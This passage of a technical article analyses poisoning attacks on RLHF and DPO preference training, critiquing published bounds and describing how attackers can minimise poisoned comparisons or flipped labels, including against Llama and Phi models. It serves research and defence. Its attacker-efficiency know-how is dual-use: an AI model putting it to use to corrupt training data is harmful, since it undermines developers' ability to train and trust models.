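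Shifting the model along a thinly covered direction does not take very many poisoned comparisons, even when the target is distant. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total honest pull along a direction with singular value s is at most √N·s at every weight vector. In the example, this limit is 316 for the thin direction and 7,071 for the other. An attacker who picks a feature that annotators rarely had to judge can therefore succeed with relatively few poisoned comparisons, even against a large dataset.

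The penalty can sometimes help the attacker. For a fixed target, raising λ adds a multiple of ω† to g, which shortens g whenever g·ω† is negative. This happens when the honest comparisons pull the weights past the target and the attacker wants to bring the weights back towards zero.

In an example with one feature, annotators compare two options whose feature values differ by 1, and the first option wins 881 of 1,000 times. Without a penalty, the learned weight is about 2. The attacker wants a weight of 1 and has B = 2.

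| λ | Total pull the attacker must supply | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| almost 0 | −149.9 | 86 |
| 100 | −49.9 | 29 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 300 | 150.1 | 539 |

At λ = 150 the penalty alone brings the weight almost to the target. At λ = 300 the learner falls short of the target, and the attacker has to push the weight up. The required pull is then almost the same size as with no penalty, but it takes six times as many comparisons. This is because records that push the weight up agree with the target and have little pull there, while records that push it down contradict the target and have a strong pull. For the same size of residual gradient, weakening a preference that annotators expressed therefore takes fewer comparisons than strengthening it.

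DPO's penalty pulls the model towards the reference policy, so it helps an attacker who wants the model to stay close to what it was before preference training.

### Enforcing a margin in RLHF

Nika and colleagues report no experiments, so their theorems have to be checked by algebra and small cases. Theorem 4.1 deals with RLHF at β = 0, where the attacker wants the target policy to beat every alternative by a margin ε′, or Mᵀω ≥ ε′ in the notation of the empty-dataset case. As the target weights they take the projection of ω̄ onto the region where these inequalities hold. Their bound is

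K ≤ ⌈((2N + λ)/ξ_max)(E² + ‖ω̄‖E)⌉, with E = ε′√(SA)/σ_min(M).

The target ω† has length at most E, so its distance from ω̄ is at most E + ‖ω̄‖. The curvature is at most 2N + λ, so ‖g‖ is at most (2N + λ)(E + ‖ω̄‖), and g·ω† is at most E(2N + λ)(E + ‖ω̄‖).

The bound holds despite the misprinted direction because it uses the product ‖g‖‖ω†‖ instead of the dot product, which leaves room for the longer attack that a badly aligned g requires. If B‖ω†‖ is at least 1.278, which the theorem's condition on feature lengths ensures for single answers, the exact count is at most ‖g‖‖ω†‖/ξ_max, rounded up. As in the empty-dataset case, the projection formula wrongly sets every margin equal to ε′, which may be impossible. It also moves an honest optimum that already exceeds every margin back to the boundary, although the proof sketch correctly notes that no attack is needed there.

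The bound can be far above the number of poisoned comparisons actually needed. In the tone and accuracy example, ε′ was 0.3, SA was 3, σ_min(M) was 0.14 and the target was (0, 3). With 10,000 honest comparisons added, ω̄ = (0, −1) and λ = 1, the bound is about 1.2 million. But if the honest data have a covariance eigenvalue of only 0.001 along accuracy, the curvature in that direction is at most 3.5, so a shift of 4 produces a residual gradient of at most 14 along accuracy. If g has no component along tone, 151 poisoned comparisons are enough. Most of the gap comes from the factor 2N, which corresponds to every honest comparison opposing the attack with its full length.

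Projection also picks the wrong target for an attacker who wants to add as few comparisons as possible, because the nearest weights may not be the ones that need the fewest. In the earlier example with two directions of curvature 1,251 and 3.5, suppose the target answer beats its rival if the sum of the two weights rises by 1. The nearest solution raises each weight by 0.5 and has a length bound of 313 comparisons. Raising only the weight on the thinly covered feature, by 1, has a length bound of 2.

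### An inverse power of the smallest eigenvalue

Theorem 4.2 covers RLHF with a reference policy μ, where the learned policy may differ from the target policy π† by a divergence of at most ε′. Let ρ be the smallest eigenvalue of the honest covariance matrix ΦΦᵀ/N. For single answers the bound in the theorem is of order

β²(KL(π†‖μ) − ε′)²/(ρ²‖Γ‖²) + N/ρ⁴.

KL is the divergence of the target policy from μ, and Γ is the average difference in features between the target policy's answers and the learned policy's answers. The second term has N² at the end of the proof but N in the theorem.

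At N = 10,000 and ρ = 0.001, the curvature calculation gives about a dozen comparisons for a unit shift, and fewer where coverage is thinner. The bound's second term is 10¹⁶ at the same values, or 10²⁰ with N², and halving ρ multiplies it by 16. Reading the bound as the number of comparisons needed would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that thin coverage protects the learner.

The inverse powers come from one step of the proof. Nika and colleagues write the attacker's best weights as the inverse of a curvature matrix times another vector, then bound their length using the largest value the inverse could have, which is large when coverage is thin. They square this bound to get a number of comparisons. The result allows for a target that might be enormously long, but the proof doesn't show that the attacker needs one. The first term is similarly odd. It grows without limit as Γ approaches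 zero and the learned policy's features come to match the target's, yet Nika and colleagues remark that fewer samples are needed in that case.

For fixed target weights, Corollary 4.2 in the same paper avoids ρ altogether:

K ≤ ⌈(λ‖ω†‖² + 2N‖ω†‖)/ξ_max⌉.

The honest comparisons have a total pull of at most 2N, and the penalty adds λ‖ω†‖. Multiplying the sum of these two terms by ‖ω†‖/ξ_max gives the bound, which grows linearly with N, as the exact count does.

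For single answers, the corollary requires ‖ω†‖ to be at least 0.64, but it doesn't state this condition. With 1,000 opposing honest comparisons and a target of length 0.1, it gives at most 719 poisoned comparisons, while the exact count in the table is 1,222. Targets this short are common in this setting. If the reward model and the policy share features, ω† = β(θ† − θ_μ), so at β = 0.1 the condition holds only when the target policy's weights are at least 6.4 away from the reference policy's. When ‖ω†‖ is below 0.64, the attacker's comparisons reach the length limit B, and the exact formula applies instead.

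### Bounds for DPO

Theorem 5.1 gives an upper bound for DPO when the attacker may miss θ† by a small distance. It starts from the honest optimum θ̄ and takes as its new target

θ̃ = θ† + (ε′)²(θ̄ − θ†)/‖θ̄ − θ†‖².

Nika and colleagues call this the projection of θ̄ onto a ball of radius ε′ around θ†. The nearest point of the ball is actually

θ† + ε′(θ̄ − θ†)/‖θ̄ − θ†‖,

because moving a distance ε′ from θ† towards θ̄ requires a vector of length ε′. If θ̄ is 3 away and the radius is 0.3, the nearest point lies 0.3 from θ† and the printed one only 0.03. The printed point is inside the ball, so the attack still succeeds, but the learner has to move 2.97 instead of 2.7. If θ̄ is already inside the ball, at a distance of 0.1, the formula sends the learner out of it, to a distance of 0.9. The slip occurs where the proof works out how far to move: it equates (1 + α)(ε′)² with ‖θ̄ − θ†‖², but the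 left-hand side should be (1 + α)²(ε′)².

Writing R for ‖θ̄ − θ†‖, the theorem's bound is

K ≤ 2⌈(Nβ + λ)|R² − (ε′)²|(3‖θ†‖ + ‖θ_μ‖ + √ε′)/(2ξ_maxR)⌉.

Nβ + λ plays the part of the curvature. A DPO comparison contributes at most β² to the curvature when features have length at most 1, so Nβ² + λ would be enough. At N = 10,000, β = 0.1 and λ = 1, this is 101 instead of 1,001. (For β above 1 the printed factor is too small to be a safe limit.)

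The last bracket is also loose. The DPO loss depends only on differences from θ_μ, so adding the same vector to θ̄, θ† and θ_μ doesn't change the number of comparisons needed, but it does change the bound. With θ_μ at zero, ‖θ†‖ = 3, R = 3 and almost no tolerance, the theorem gives a bound of about 97,000 comparisons. Using the smaller curvature and the exact formula lowers the bound to 4,276.

The attack behind the bound does point in the right direction, because the supporting lemma for DPO uses matched pairs of comparisons whose differences lie along g. These pairs cancel g even when it is not parallel to θ† − θ_μ.

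Theorem 5.2 is a lower bound for DPO. With D for ‖θ† − θ_μ‖,

K ≥ 2⌈λ(D − √ε′)²/(2ξ_max)⌉ − N.

The argument is that the honest and added comparisons together form a dataset that produces the target, so their total number, N + K, cannot be smaller than the number an attacker would need starting from nothing. This is correct, except that rounding to an even number can overstate the minimum by one.

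But subtracting N treats every honest comparison as one that the attacker would have chosen to write. Each additional honest record lowers the bound by one, even if it contradicts the target and makes the attack harder. Once N reaches λ(D − √ε′)²/ξ_max, the bound is zero or negative and gives the defender no information. At λ = 1 and N = 10,000, the bound is positive only if the target is more than 53 away from the reference policy. For the datasets that Kusaka and colleagues used, the distance would have to exceed 33 for the smallest and 212 for the largest.

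The lower bound in Theorem 5.2 can be far below the number of poisoned comparisons actually needed. For example, with 1,000 honest comparisons that directly oppose a target with D = 1, β = 0.1, λ = 1 and no tolerance, the theorem gives K ≥ −996, while the exact count is 1,233. The gap and length bounds use the honest comparisons that Theorem 5.2 subtracts. They also hold for DPO, with βΔψ as the feature difference and θ† − θ_μ in place of ω†.

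### Is DPO harder to poison than RLHF?

In Theorem 6.1, Nika and colleagues divide the lower bound for DPO from Theorem 5.2 by the upper bound for RLHF from Corollary 4.2. They call the quotient κ₁ and conclude that a DPO attack needs at least κ₁ times as many poisoned comparisons as an RLHF attack. They claim that distance from μ favours DPO because κ₁ grows with D.

The inequality holds if both bounds are valid, but κ₁ must be above 1 for it to show that DPO is harder to poison. A value of 0.2 would be compatible with DPO needing a fifth as many poisoned comparisons, the same number, or many more. A small κ₁ may only mean that one of the bounds is loose.

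For a reward model and a policy with the same features, κ₁ exceeds 1 only when D, the distance from the reference policy, is very large. At N = 10,000, β = 0.1 and λ = 1, D has to be above roughly 2,020. Weights that far away could change the log-odds between two answers by more than 4,000. As D increases further, κ₁ levels off at 1/β², which is 100 here, because the upper bound for RLHF eventually grows with D² as well. This contradicts the paper's claim that κ₁ grows in proportion to D.

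The exact formula can be used to compare RLHF and DPO directly if DPO is written in the reward model's coordinates, where its penalty is λ/β². The honest comparisons contribute equally to the residual gradient in both methods. At D = 3, β = 0.1 and λ = 1, the target's length in these coordinates is 0.3, and the penalty contributes 0.3 to the residual gradient in RLHF and 30 in DPO. If the honest comparisons contribute a gradient of length 2 and directly oppose the target, the numbers of poisoned comparisons needed are as follows.

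| Honest comparisons | Added for RLHF | Added for DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 43 |
| 100 | 183 | 225 |
| 1,000 | 1,823 | 1,865 |
| 10,000 | 18,222 | 18,264 |

The attacker needs 42 more comparisons with DPO in every row. This is a 43-fold difference without honest data, but only about 0.2% with 10,000 opposing comparisons. The extra comparisons are needed because of the penalty, which does not grow with the dataset. Choosing DPO for this reason would therefore give little protection to a developer with plenty of honest data.

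If the attacker wants to hold the model back instead, the order is reversed, and RLHF takes more poisoned comparisons than DPO. Suppose the honest comparisons pull the model past the same target with a total of 60. The attacker has to cancel 59.7 in RLHF, which takes 47 comparisons, and 30 in DPO, which takes 24.

This assumes shared, fixed features and the same λ. If the features differ, the reward weights must reproduce the score differences that β(θ† − θ_μ) implies, and the length of the weight vector depends on how the reward features express those differences. Weak reward features require a longer weight vector, which can increase the number of poisoned comparisons needed for RLHF even if the distance between the policies stays the same.

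Measurements on neural models don't support the idea that DPO is safer. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* reports attacks on 7-billion-parameter Llama, Mistral and Gemma models in which poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data was enough to produce harmful behaviour. It contrasts this with the 4% or more needed for backdoor attacks, which make a model misbehave when a prompt contains a hidden trigger, on RLHF pipelines that use PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning algorithm). The result doesn't refute Theorem 6.1, because the models learn their own features and the attackers wanted harmful behaviour, not an exact weight vector. But it is evidence against using the theorem to predict that DPO will resist poisoning in practice.

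## Flipping labels when there are more comparisons than features

A malicious annotator who can change only the labels has to work with the comparisons already in the dataset. In the kettle example, no set of flips reached the target. But larger datasets can have dozens of comparisons for every feature, and many different sets of flips then have the same effect on the learner. Kusaka and colleagues show how to find the smallest of these sets. Their attacker starts from a set of flips that already works, perhaps one produced by another attack, and looks for a smaller set that leads the learner to the same reward.

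### Label probabilities instead of labels

Let ηᵢ be the probability that the label on comparison i names the honest winner. The honest label vector η_O then consists of ones, and a flip lowers one entry to 0. Kusaka and colleagues let the attacker choose any value in between, and they assume that the learner minimises the expected loss

L(ω; η) = −Σ [ηᵢ log σ(zᵢ·ω) + (1 − ηᵢ) log σ(−zᵢ·ω)].

A fractional label makes sense if several people judge each pair. With m labels per pair, ηᵢ can be any multiple of 1/m. The cost of the attack is the sum of the absolute changes in η, so reversing a pair completely costs 1. (With m labels per pair, the number of flipped labels is m times the cost.)

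### Which label vectors teach the same reward

Because log σ(t) = t − log(1 + e^t) and log σ(−t) = −log(1 + e^t), the loss simplifies to

L(ω; η) = Σ log(1 + e^(zᵢ·ω)) − ω·Φη.

The labels now appear only in Φη, a vector with one entry per feature. Two label vectors with the same Φη give the same loss at every ω, so the learner ends with the same weights. Conversely, label vectors that share a minimiser must share Φη, because the gradient vanishes only when Φη = Φσ(Φᵀω), with σ applied to each entry.

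A ridge penalty adds λω to the right-hand side of this condition. This term doesn't involve the labels, so the equivalence also holds for the penalised loss. DPO with the same fixed features multiplies every column of Φ by β, so any two sets of flips that are interchangeable for the reward model are also interchangeable for DPO.

Let η_A be the label vector of the known attack, v = η_A − η_O the change it makes, and ζ the change made by its replacement. Theorem 1 states that the cheapest replacement solves

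minimise Σ|ζᵢ| subject to Φζ = Φv and 0 ≤ η_O + ζ ≤ 1.

Splitting each ζᵢ into a positive and a negative part turns this into a linear programme, which standard software can solve. The known attack satisfies the constraints, so the replacement's objective value is never higher than the known attack's.

Suppose there is one feature and five comparisons, with Φ = (1, 1, 1, 1, 4) and all labels 1. Flipping the first four labels lowers Φη from 8 to 4. Flipping only the last label also lowers it to 4, so one flip produces the same learned reward as four. Both attacks erase the preference for any λ, because at ω = 0 every predicted probability is 1/2 and Φσ(Φᵀω) is also 4, which makes the learned weight zero.

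Kusaka and colleagues use no penalty, so they need the columns of Φ to span every possible feature difference. Otherwise, several weight vectors could minimise the loss but give different predictions for pairs outside the dataset. A positive λ would also make the minimum unique, but it limits which weights the attacker can reach. At λ = 1, the honest labels in the example give a weight of about 1.07, and no labelling gives a weight outside ±1.07 because Φη stays between 0 and 8. Without the penalty, the attacker can reach any finite target ω† by setting the label probabilities to σ(Φᵀω†).

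The minimum of the linear programme is also a lower bound on the number of whole-label flips that reproduce the same weights, because whole labels are a special case of fractional ones. Finding the smallest set of whole flips is much harder, but most labels in the programme's solution are usually whole already. If a linear programme has an optimum, it has one at a corner of its feasible region, and with d equations, at most d label probabilities at that corner lie strictly between 0 and 1. The attacker can round those. Kusaka and colleagues round every entry to the nearest multiple of 1/m and call the whole procedure Poisoning Cost Minimization (PCM).

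### Bounds from a projection

The matrix Φ⁺Φ projects a vector v of label changes onto the row space of Φ, giving h = Φ⁺Φv. Since Φ maps the remainder, v − h, to zero, that part of the attack uses flips but doesn't affect the learner.

Any replacement ζ with Φζ = Φv has the same projection h. It follows that ‖h‖² = h·ζ, which is at most the largest |hᵢ| times Σ|ζᵢ|. The cost is therefore at least

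‖h‖² / max|hᵢ|.

This is the lower bound in Theorem 2, which Kusaka and colleagues derive from the dual of the linear programme. In the example, v = (−1, −1, −1, −1, 0) and h = −(0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8). The squared length of h and its largest absolute entry are both 0.8, so the lower bound is 1 and the single flip is optimal.

For an upper bound, the attacker could use h itself as the replacement. In the example, this gives label probabilities of 0.8 for the first four comparisons and 0.2 for the last, at a cost of 1.6. Usually, though, η_O + h has some entries below 0 or above 1, so Theorem 3 mixes h with the original attack v until every entry is between 0 and 1. The share of v in the mixture is α*/(α* + ᾱ), where α* is the largest overshoot and ᾱ is the smallest distance from an entry of η_A to 0 or 1.

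If the original attack flips whole labels, every entry of η_A is 0 or 1 and ᾱ is zero. If h overshoots at all, the mixture is then just v, and Theorem 3 guarantees no reduction in the number of flips. When λ = 0, the attacker can replace η_A with the probabilities predicted by the attack's learned weights, which have the same Φη and lie strictly between 0 and 1. The resulting bound may be lower, but it may also exceed the original number of flips.

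Kusaka and colleagues use the lower bound to describe the risk of employing an untrusted annotator. They argue that if the annotator labels k comparisons, the developer should prepare for every label vector whose lower bound is at most k, a much larger set than the vectors within k flips of the honest labels. This rule is cautious because a lower bound of at most k does not prove that k flips are enough.

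### When the sizes of the singular values matter

The projection depends on the row space of Φ but not on the sizes of its nonzero singular values. Φ multiplies each direction by its singular value and Φ⁺ divides by it, so the two cancel. Likewise, rescaling a feature multiplies both sides of its equation in Φζ = Φv by the same number, which leaves the constraint unchanged. If Φ were (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.04), its singular value would be 0.045 instead of 4.47, but the smallest attack would still have size 1. Thin coverage let an attacker who adds comparisons reach some targets with only a few of them. But when an attacker must reproduce another attack exactly by flipping labels, a thinly covered direction imposes an equation as strict as any other.

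The sizes return once the attacker accepts an approximate target. Suppose the replacement leaves a label error of length e along a direction with singular value s. Φ turns this into a gradient error of se, and dividing by the curvature gives a weight error of about

se/(λ + ws²),

where w is the slope of σ, as before. In the earlier example with 10,000 honest comparisons, the singular values were about 71 and 3.2. With w = 1/4 and almost no penalty, a label error of 0.5 shifts the weights by 0.03 along the well-covered direction and by 0.63 along the thin one. An attacker who can tolerate an error of 0.1 may therefore be able to leave out some flips along the well-covered direction but has to match the thin one closely. At λ = 100, the errors are 0.026 and 0.015, so the thin direction becomes the more forgiving one.

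In their work on defences, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) also divide the gradient error by a curvature to bound how far flips can move a DPO policy's weights. That curvature is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of the feature differences, so the bound can be very loose if the comparisons barely cover even one direction. A quadratic penalty raises the curvature, but it also biases the policy even when nobody has attacked the data.

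### More features mean more equations

Each independent feature adds an equation to Φζ = Φv, which implies Proposition 4. If two feature sets can both express the target reward, and the row space of the first set's design matrix contains that of the second's, then reaching the target takes at least as many label flips with the first set as with the second.

If we add a second feature to the five comparisons, one that differs only in the fifth pair, by 1, Φ gains the row (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). To teach a reward of zero, the attacker must now lower the first entry of Φη by 4 and the second by 0.5. Lowering the second entry requires half a flip of the fifth comparison, and lowering the first then requires a total of two flips among the other four. The number of flips needed rises from 1 to 2.5. With one label per pair, no set of whole flips achieves this exactly. With two labels per pair, the attacker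 can do it by flipping five of the ten labels.

Kusaka and colleagues conclude that models with more features are more robust to label flipping. The proposition supports this only for a target that both feature sets can express. A larger feature set can also express rewards that the smaller one cannot, and an attacker may be able to plant some of these with few flips. A feature that is a weighted sum of the others adds no equation and so no protection. The result is also specific to flips, since *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) shows that extra dimensions help an attacker who can write the features, even against robust training.

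### When training also changes the features

When developers train the whole language model, several combinations of features and weights may minimise the loss on the same labels, and the one that training reaches depends on the starting point and the training algorithm. Kusaka and colleagues therefore relax the definition of success and count an attack as successful if the target reward is one of the minimisers, even if training could end at another.

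Under this definition, the attacker needs the equation Φζ = Φv to hold for only one set of features that can express the target. One option is the set that the target reward itself uses, so the cost is no higher than in the fixed-feature problem with those features. The worst case for the developer is a set of features whose design matrix has a row space containing only the target's own score gaps. All the equations then collapse into one:

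Σ tᵢζᵢ = Σ tᵢvᵢ,

where tᵢ is the score gap of comparison i under the target reward. Theorem 6 proves that the cost is never lower than the minimum of this one-equation problem, and that it equals this minimum if the model can learn such features.

With only one equation to satisfy, the attacker can flip the comparisons with the largest gaps and ignore everything else about them. Suppose the original attack flips 500 comparisons whose honest winners each trail by 1 under the target, and the dataset contains another 200 whose honest winners each trail by 4. Flipping 125 of those 200 instead also satisfies the equation.

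Kusaka and colleagues warn that this figure may be too conservative for planning a defence. The required features may not exist, optimisation may stop short of a minimum, and training may settle on a different reward that fits the labels equally well. They expect such an attack would not produce the target reward in practice. The theorem is still useful as a lower limit, because with fewer flips the target reward can't be a minimiser.

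### Savings on synthetic data

To measure the reduction, Kusaka and colleagues drew the features of both answers in each pair from a standard normal distribution and set all honest labels to 1. They kept the features fixed and ran five trials, each on a newly drawn dataset.

One original attack flipped each comparison with a probability of 10%. The other was based on a method from *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) that makes a language model write longer answers. That method takes the pairs in which the annotator preferred the shorter answer, keeps those whose two answers get similar scores from a clean reward model, and flips the ones with the greatest difference in length. The synthetic version aimed to increase the first feature instead of length, and also flipped 10% of the comparisons.

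PCM began to reduce the total label change in both attacks when N was about five times the number of features, d. A rough calculation for random flips gives a similar threshold. If the attack flips a fraction ρ of the comparisons, the projection keeps about d/N of the squared length of v, so ‖h‖² is about ρd. For normally distributed entries, the total label change, Σ|hᵢ|, is then about 0.8√(ρdN). This is less than the original ρN once N exceeds 0.64d/ρ, which is 6.4d at a flip rate of 10% and about 13d at 5%.

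When Σ|hᵢ| was below the original cost, the cost after PCM lay between the lower bound and Σ|hᵢ|, though Theorem 3 does not guarantee this. Σ|hᵢ| was 3 to 4 times the lower bound. If the entries of h were normally distributed, this ratio would be about 2.8 for 1,000 comparisons and 3.6 for 100,000, because the lower bound divides by the largest entry of h, which is several times the typical one.

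For random flips, the saving grew linearly with N. It grew more slowly for the RLHFPoison attack, probably because that attack already selects pairs with large differences in the feature it is meant to increase, so fewer efficient substitutes remain.

Rounding the label probabilities had little effect on the number of flips, but it made the replacement attack less accurate. Kusaka and colleagues measured the error as the distance between the preferences predicted under the replacement and original attacks, divided by the change the original attack had caused. With one label per pair, this error could be as low as about 0.1 in large datasets, and using more labels per pair reduced it. This fits the corner argument, which leaves at most d labels to round, each by no more than 1/(2m).

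### Savings on language models

The theory assumes that training leaves the model's features unchanged, but in the language-model experiments Kusaka and colleagues trained whole models with DPO. They first used RLHFPoison to flip 5% of the labels in each dataset to make answers longer. They then used PCM, with the features of the initial model, to search for a smaller set of flips to replace these. The models were Phi-3.5-mini, with 3,072 features, Llama-2-7b, with 4,096, and Llama-2-13b, with 5,120. Two of the datasets were PKU-SafeRLHF, with 73,907 comparisons, and HH-RLHF, with 160,800.

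For each test prompt, they measured the increase in answer length relative to a model trained on the honest labels. The table gives the average increase with its standard error.

| Dataset and model | Comparisons per feature | Flips saved by PCM | Length increase, RLHFPoison | Length increase, with PCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44 ± 1% | 40 ± 1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29 ± 2% | 29 ± 1% |
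| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25 ± 1% | 37 ± 1% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55 ± 2% | 27 ± 2% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108 ± 36% | 87 ± 5% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163 ± 55% | 127 ± 15% |

The saving rises with the number of comparisons per feature in all six cases. The smallest saving, 8.2%, occurs at 14 comparisons per feature, close to the rough threshold of 13 for random flips at a 5% rate. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, PCM reduced the attack from about 8,040 flips to about 5,600.

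The evidence that the attack with fewer flips has the same effect is weaker. On HH-RLHF, PCM halved the increase in length for Phi-3.5-mini while removing less than a third of the flips. For Llama-2-13b on PKU-SafeRLHF, the increase in length grew by about half with fewer flips. Neither change would be this large relative to its standard error if the two label sets had produced the same reward. The drops for the two Llama models on HH-RLHF are within the uncertainty.

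Part of the mismatch may come from features changing during training, and part from rounding. With one label per pair, the solution for Phi-3.5-mini can contain up to 3,072 fractional labels, which is large compared with 5,600 flips. The comparison also lacks a control in which RLHFPoison flips fewer labels, choosing the most effective ones, so it's unclear how much of the remaining effect comes from PCM's choice of flips.

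PCM's flips may also be easier to notice. RLHFPoison flips only pairs that a clean reward model scores similarly, where a wrong label looks like an ordinary disagreement. The linear programme has no such restriction and may flip pairs with an obvious winner.

On a third dataset, Social-Reasoning-RLHF, PCM did not reduce the number of flips. Kusaka and colleagues set aside 20% of its 3,820 comparisons for testing, which left 3,056 for training, fewer than the number of features in any of the three models. When the columns of Φ are linearly independent, Φζ = Φv has only one solution, ζ = v, so no replacement with fewer flips exists.

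The same limit applies to a single annotator in a large project. The linear programme can flip labels anywhere in the dataset, but an annotator can change only the labels on their assigned pairs. With fixed features, an annotator who labels no more than d pairs with linearly independent feature differences cannot reproduce an attack exactly with fewer flips. For HH-RLHF and Phi-3.5-mini, a developer could meet this condition by dividing the work among 53 or more annotators who don't collude. PCM could then no longer reduce the number of flips, but each annotator could still carry out the original attack on their own share.

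## Certificates that a given number of flipped labels cannot succeed

PCM starts from an attack that already works. A developer usually has only a dataset and a policy that no attacker should be able to induce, and wants to know whether flipping K labels could make training produce that policy. For DPO with log-linear policies, Yang and colleagues give conditions, which they call certificates, under which no set of K flips can succeed.

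Each flip adds a fixed vector to the gradient: β times the comparison's feature difference, Δψ. Yang and colleagues collect these vectors in a matrix V, which is the design matrix Φ of the DPO learner. To make the learner end exactly at the target weights θ†, the attacker needs a vector x of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each flipped label, such that

Vx = −g.

An attacker who can leave a gradient of length ε uncancelled needs only ‖Vx + g‖ ≤ ε.

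### Choosing whole columns

The search is hard because the attacker must either include a whole column or leave it out. There are about 100 million ways to flip seven labels out of 50, and about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ ways to flip ten out of 401.

Yang and colleagues state that deciding whether a successful set of flips exists is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. With a single feature, the columns are ordinary numbers, and the attacker needs some of them to add up to −g. If the columns are 3, 5, 8 and 13 and −g is 16, flipping 3, 5 and 8 works, but flipping 3 and 13 also works and uses one fewer flip. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. Scaling the numbers down to respect the limit on feature lengths doesn't change the answer, and with a positive penalty, any required total can be produced by choosing a suitable target weight. A fast method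 for every flipping problem would therefore also solve every subset-sum problem.

With many features, the problem is hard even when the entries of V and g are small. If every entry of V is 0 or 1 and every entry of −g is 1, the attacker needs a set of comparisons that covers each feature exactly once. This is the exact cover problem, which is NP-hard.

A certificate uses a short calculation to show that no set of K flipped labels can succeed against a particular dataset. NP-hardness does not give this guarantee, because it describes only the worst case.

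### Length, singular value and coherence

All three certificates compare the length of the gradient the attacker has to cancel, which is at least ‖g‖ − ε, with the greatest possible length of a sum of K columns.

The length limit follows in the same way as the length bound for added comparisons, with 2β as the greatest length of a column:

K ≥ (‖g‖ − ε)/(2β).

A small β protects the learner mainly through the penalty. Yang and colleagues remark that a smaller β weakens each flip, so cancelling a fixed g may take more flips. But g also changes with β, because the honest comparisons' contribution to it shrinks along with the columns. Only the penalty's contribution, λ(θ† − θ_μ), keeps its size.

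The second certificate uses the largest singular value of V, written ‖V‖₂, which is the most that V can stretch any vector. A vector with K ones has length √K, so

‖g‖ − ε ≤ √K‖V‖₂, or K ≥ (‖g‖ − ε)²/‖V‖₂².

The third uses the coherence γ, the greatest absolute cosine between two columns. Let B be the length of the longest column. The squared length of a sum of K columns consists of K squared lengths, each at most B², and K(K − 1) products of different columns, each at most γB². A successful attack therefore requires

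(‖g‖ − ε)² ≤ B²(K + γK(K − 1)).

At γ = 1, this is the length limit with B in place of 2β. If the columns are perpendicular, γ is 0 and the number of flips must grow with the square of ‖g‖. Absolute cosines make the certificate weaker than necessary, because two columns that point in opposite directions have an absolute cosine of 1 even though flipping both achieves nothing. The derivation also works with the greatest signed cosine, as long as some pair has a positive cosine.

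### Which limit is stronger

If V has 1,000 columns of length 1, spread evenly over ten dimensions, its ten squared singular values add up to 1,000, so each is 100. With ε = 0, the limits are as follows.

| ‖g‖ | Length limit | Singular-value limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 flips | 9 flips |
| 100 | 100 flips | 100 flips |
| 300 | 300 flips | 900 flips |

The length limit is stronger below ‖g‖ = 100, where the two limits are equal, and the singular-value limit is stronger above it. In general, they are equal at K = ‖V‖₂²/B², which is N/d when the columns are evenly spread and have equal length. In that case, the singular-value limit is stronger only for attacks that flip more than 1/d of the labels.

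Both limits can be exact. Suppose the data contain 100 identical columns along each of ten perpendicular axes. Flipping 30 columns on one axis gives a vector of length 30. Once an axis has no columns left, the attacker has to use another, and the sum of perpendicular vectors is shorter than their combined lengths. Flipping every column on nine axes takes 900 flips and gives a vector of length 300.

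If all the columns are parallel, ‖V‖₂² is N, and the singular-value limit never exceeds the length limit. Data that cover some directions much more than others fall between the two cases. The largest singular value corresponds to the best-covered direction, so the certificate is computed as if the attacker's target lay in that direction, even when it lies in a poorly covered one.

A gradient of 100 corresponds to an ambitious attack. The curvature from the data is at most ‖V‖₂²/4, which is 25 here, so with a small penalty the target must be at least 4 away from the honest optimum. For a fixed target, ‖g‖ and ‖V‖₂² both grow in proportion to N if new honest comparisons resemble the old ones. Both limits then grow linearly with the dataset, as does the number of poisoned comparisons needed when the attacker adds comparisons instead of flipping labels.

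Coherence helps little in this example because 1,000 columns in ten dimensions cannot all be far apart. By the Welch bound, some pair must have an absolute cosine of at least 0.31. Even at that value, the coherence limit for ‖g‖ = 300 would be 534 flips, well below 900. A single pair of near-duplicates raises γ to almost 1 and reduces the certificate to the length limit, even if the other columns are varied.

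### A stronger limit from the same data

All three certificates ignore the direction of g. Using it gives a stronger limit at the cost of one sort. Let u be the unit vector along −g. The flipped columns must satisfy

Σ vᵢ·u ≥ ‖g‖ − ε, summed over the flipped comparisons.

The developer computes vᵢ·u for every comparison, sorts the results from largest to smallest, and adds them in that order until the total reaches ‖g‖ − ε. No attack can succeed with fewer flips than the number of terms added. This limit is never weaker than the other three, because the projections of K columns on u cannot add up to more than the length of the columns' sum.

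If the 1,000 columns point in random directions instead of along ten axes, this limit is about 48 flips for ‖g‖ = 30, compared with 30 from the length limit. For ‖g‖ = 300, the attack is impossible, because about 500 columns have a positive projection on any given direction and those projections add up to about 129, less than the required 300.

A number of flips can pass a certificate's test even when no attack exists. In the kettle example, ‖g‖ is 0.69, the columns have length 0.5 and ‖V‖₂ is 0.7. The length and coherence limits require at least two flips and the singular-value limit requires at least one, yet none of the four patterns of flips reaches the target.

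### From a leftover gradient to a policy error

An attacker who fails to cancel g completely may still get close to the target policy. The bound used in the kettle example, the length of the leftover gradient divided by the smallest curvature, has a short derivation. Let m be the smallest curvature of the loss, r the gradient left over at θ†, and Δ the difference between the target weights and the weights the learner actually reaches. The gradient is zero at the learned weights and rises at a rate of at least m on the way to the target, so

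m‖Δ‖² ≤ r·Δ ≤ ‖r‖‖Δ‖, which gives ‖Δ‖ ≤ ‖r‖/m.

The derivation requires m > 0 (strong convexity), which a positive λ guarantees. Flipping a label doesn't change the curvature at any given weights, because the logistic loss has the same curvature at z and −z. The developer can therefore compute the curvature without knowing which labels the attacker flipped.

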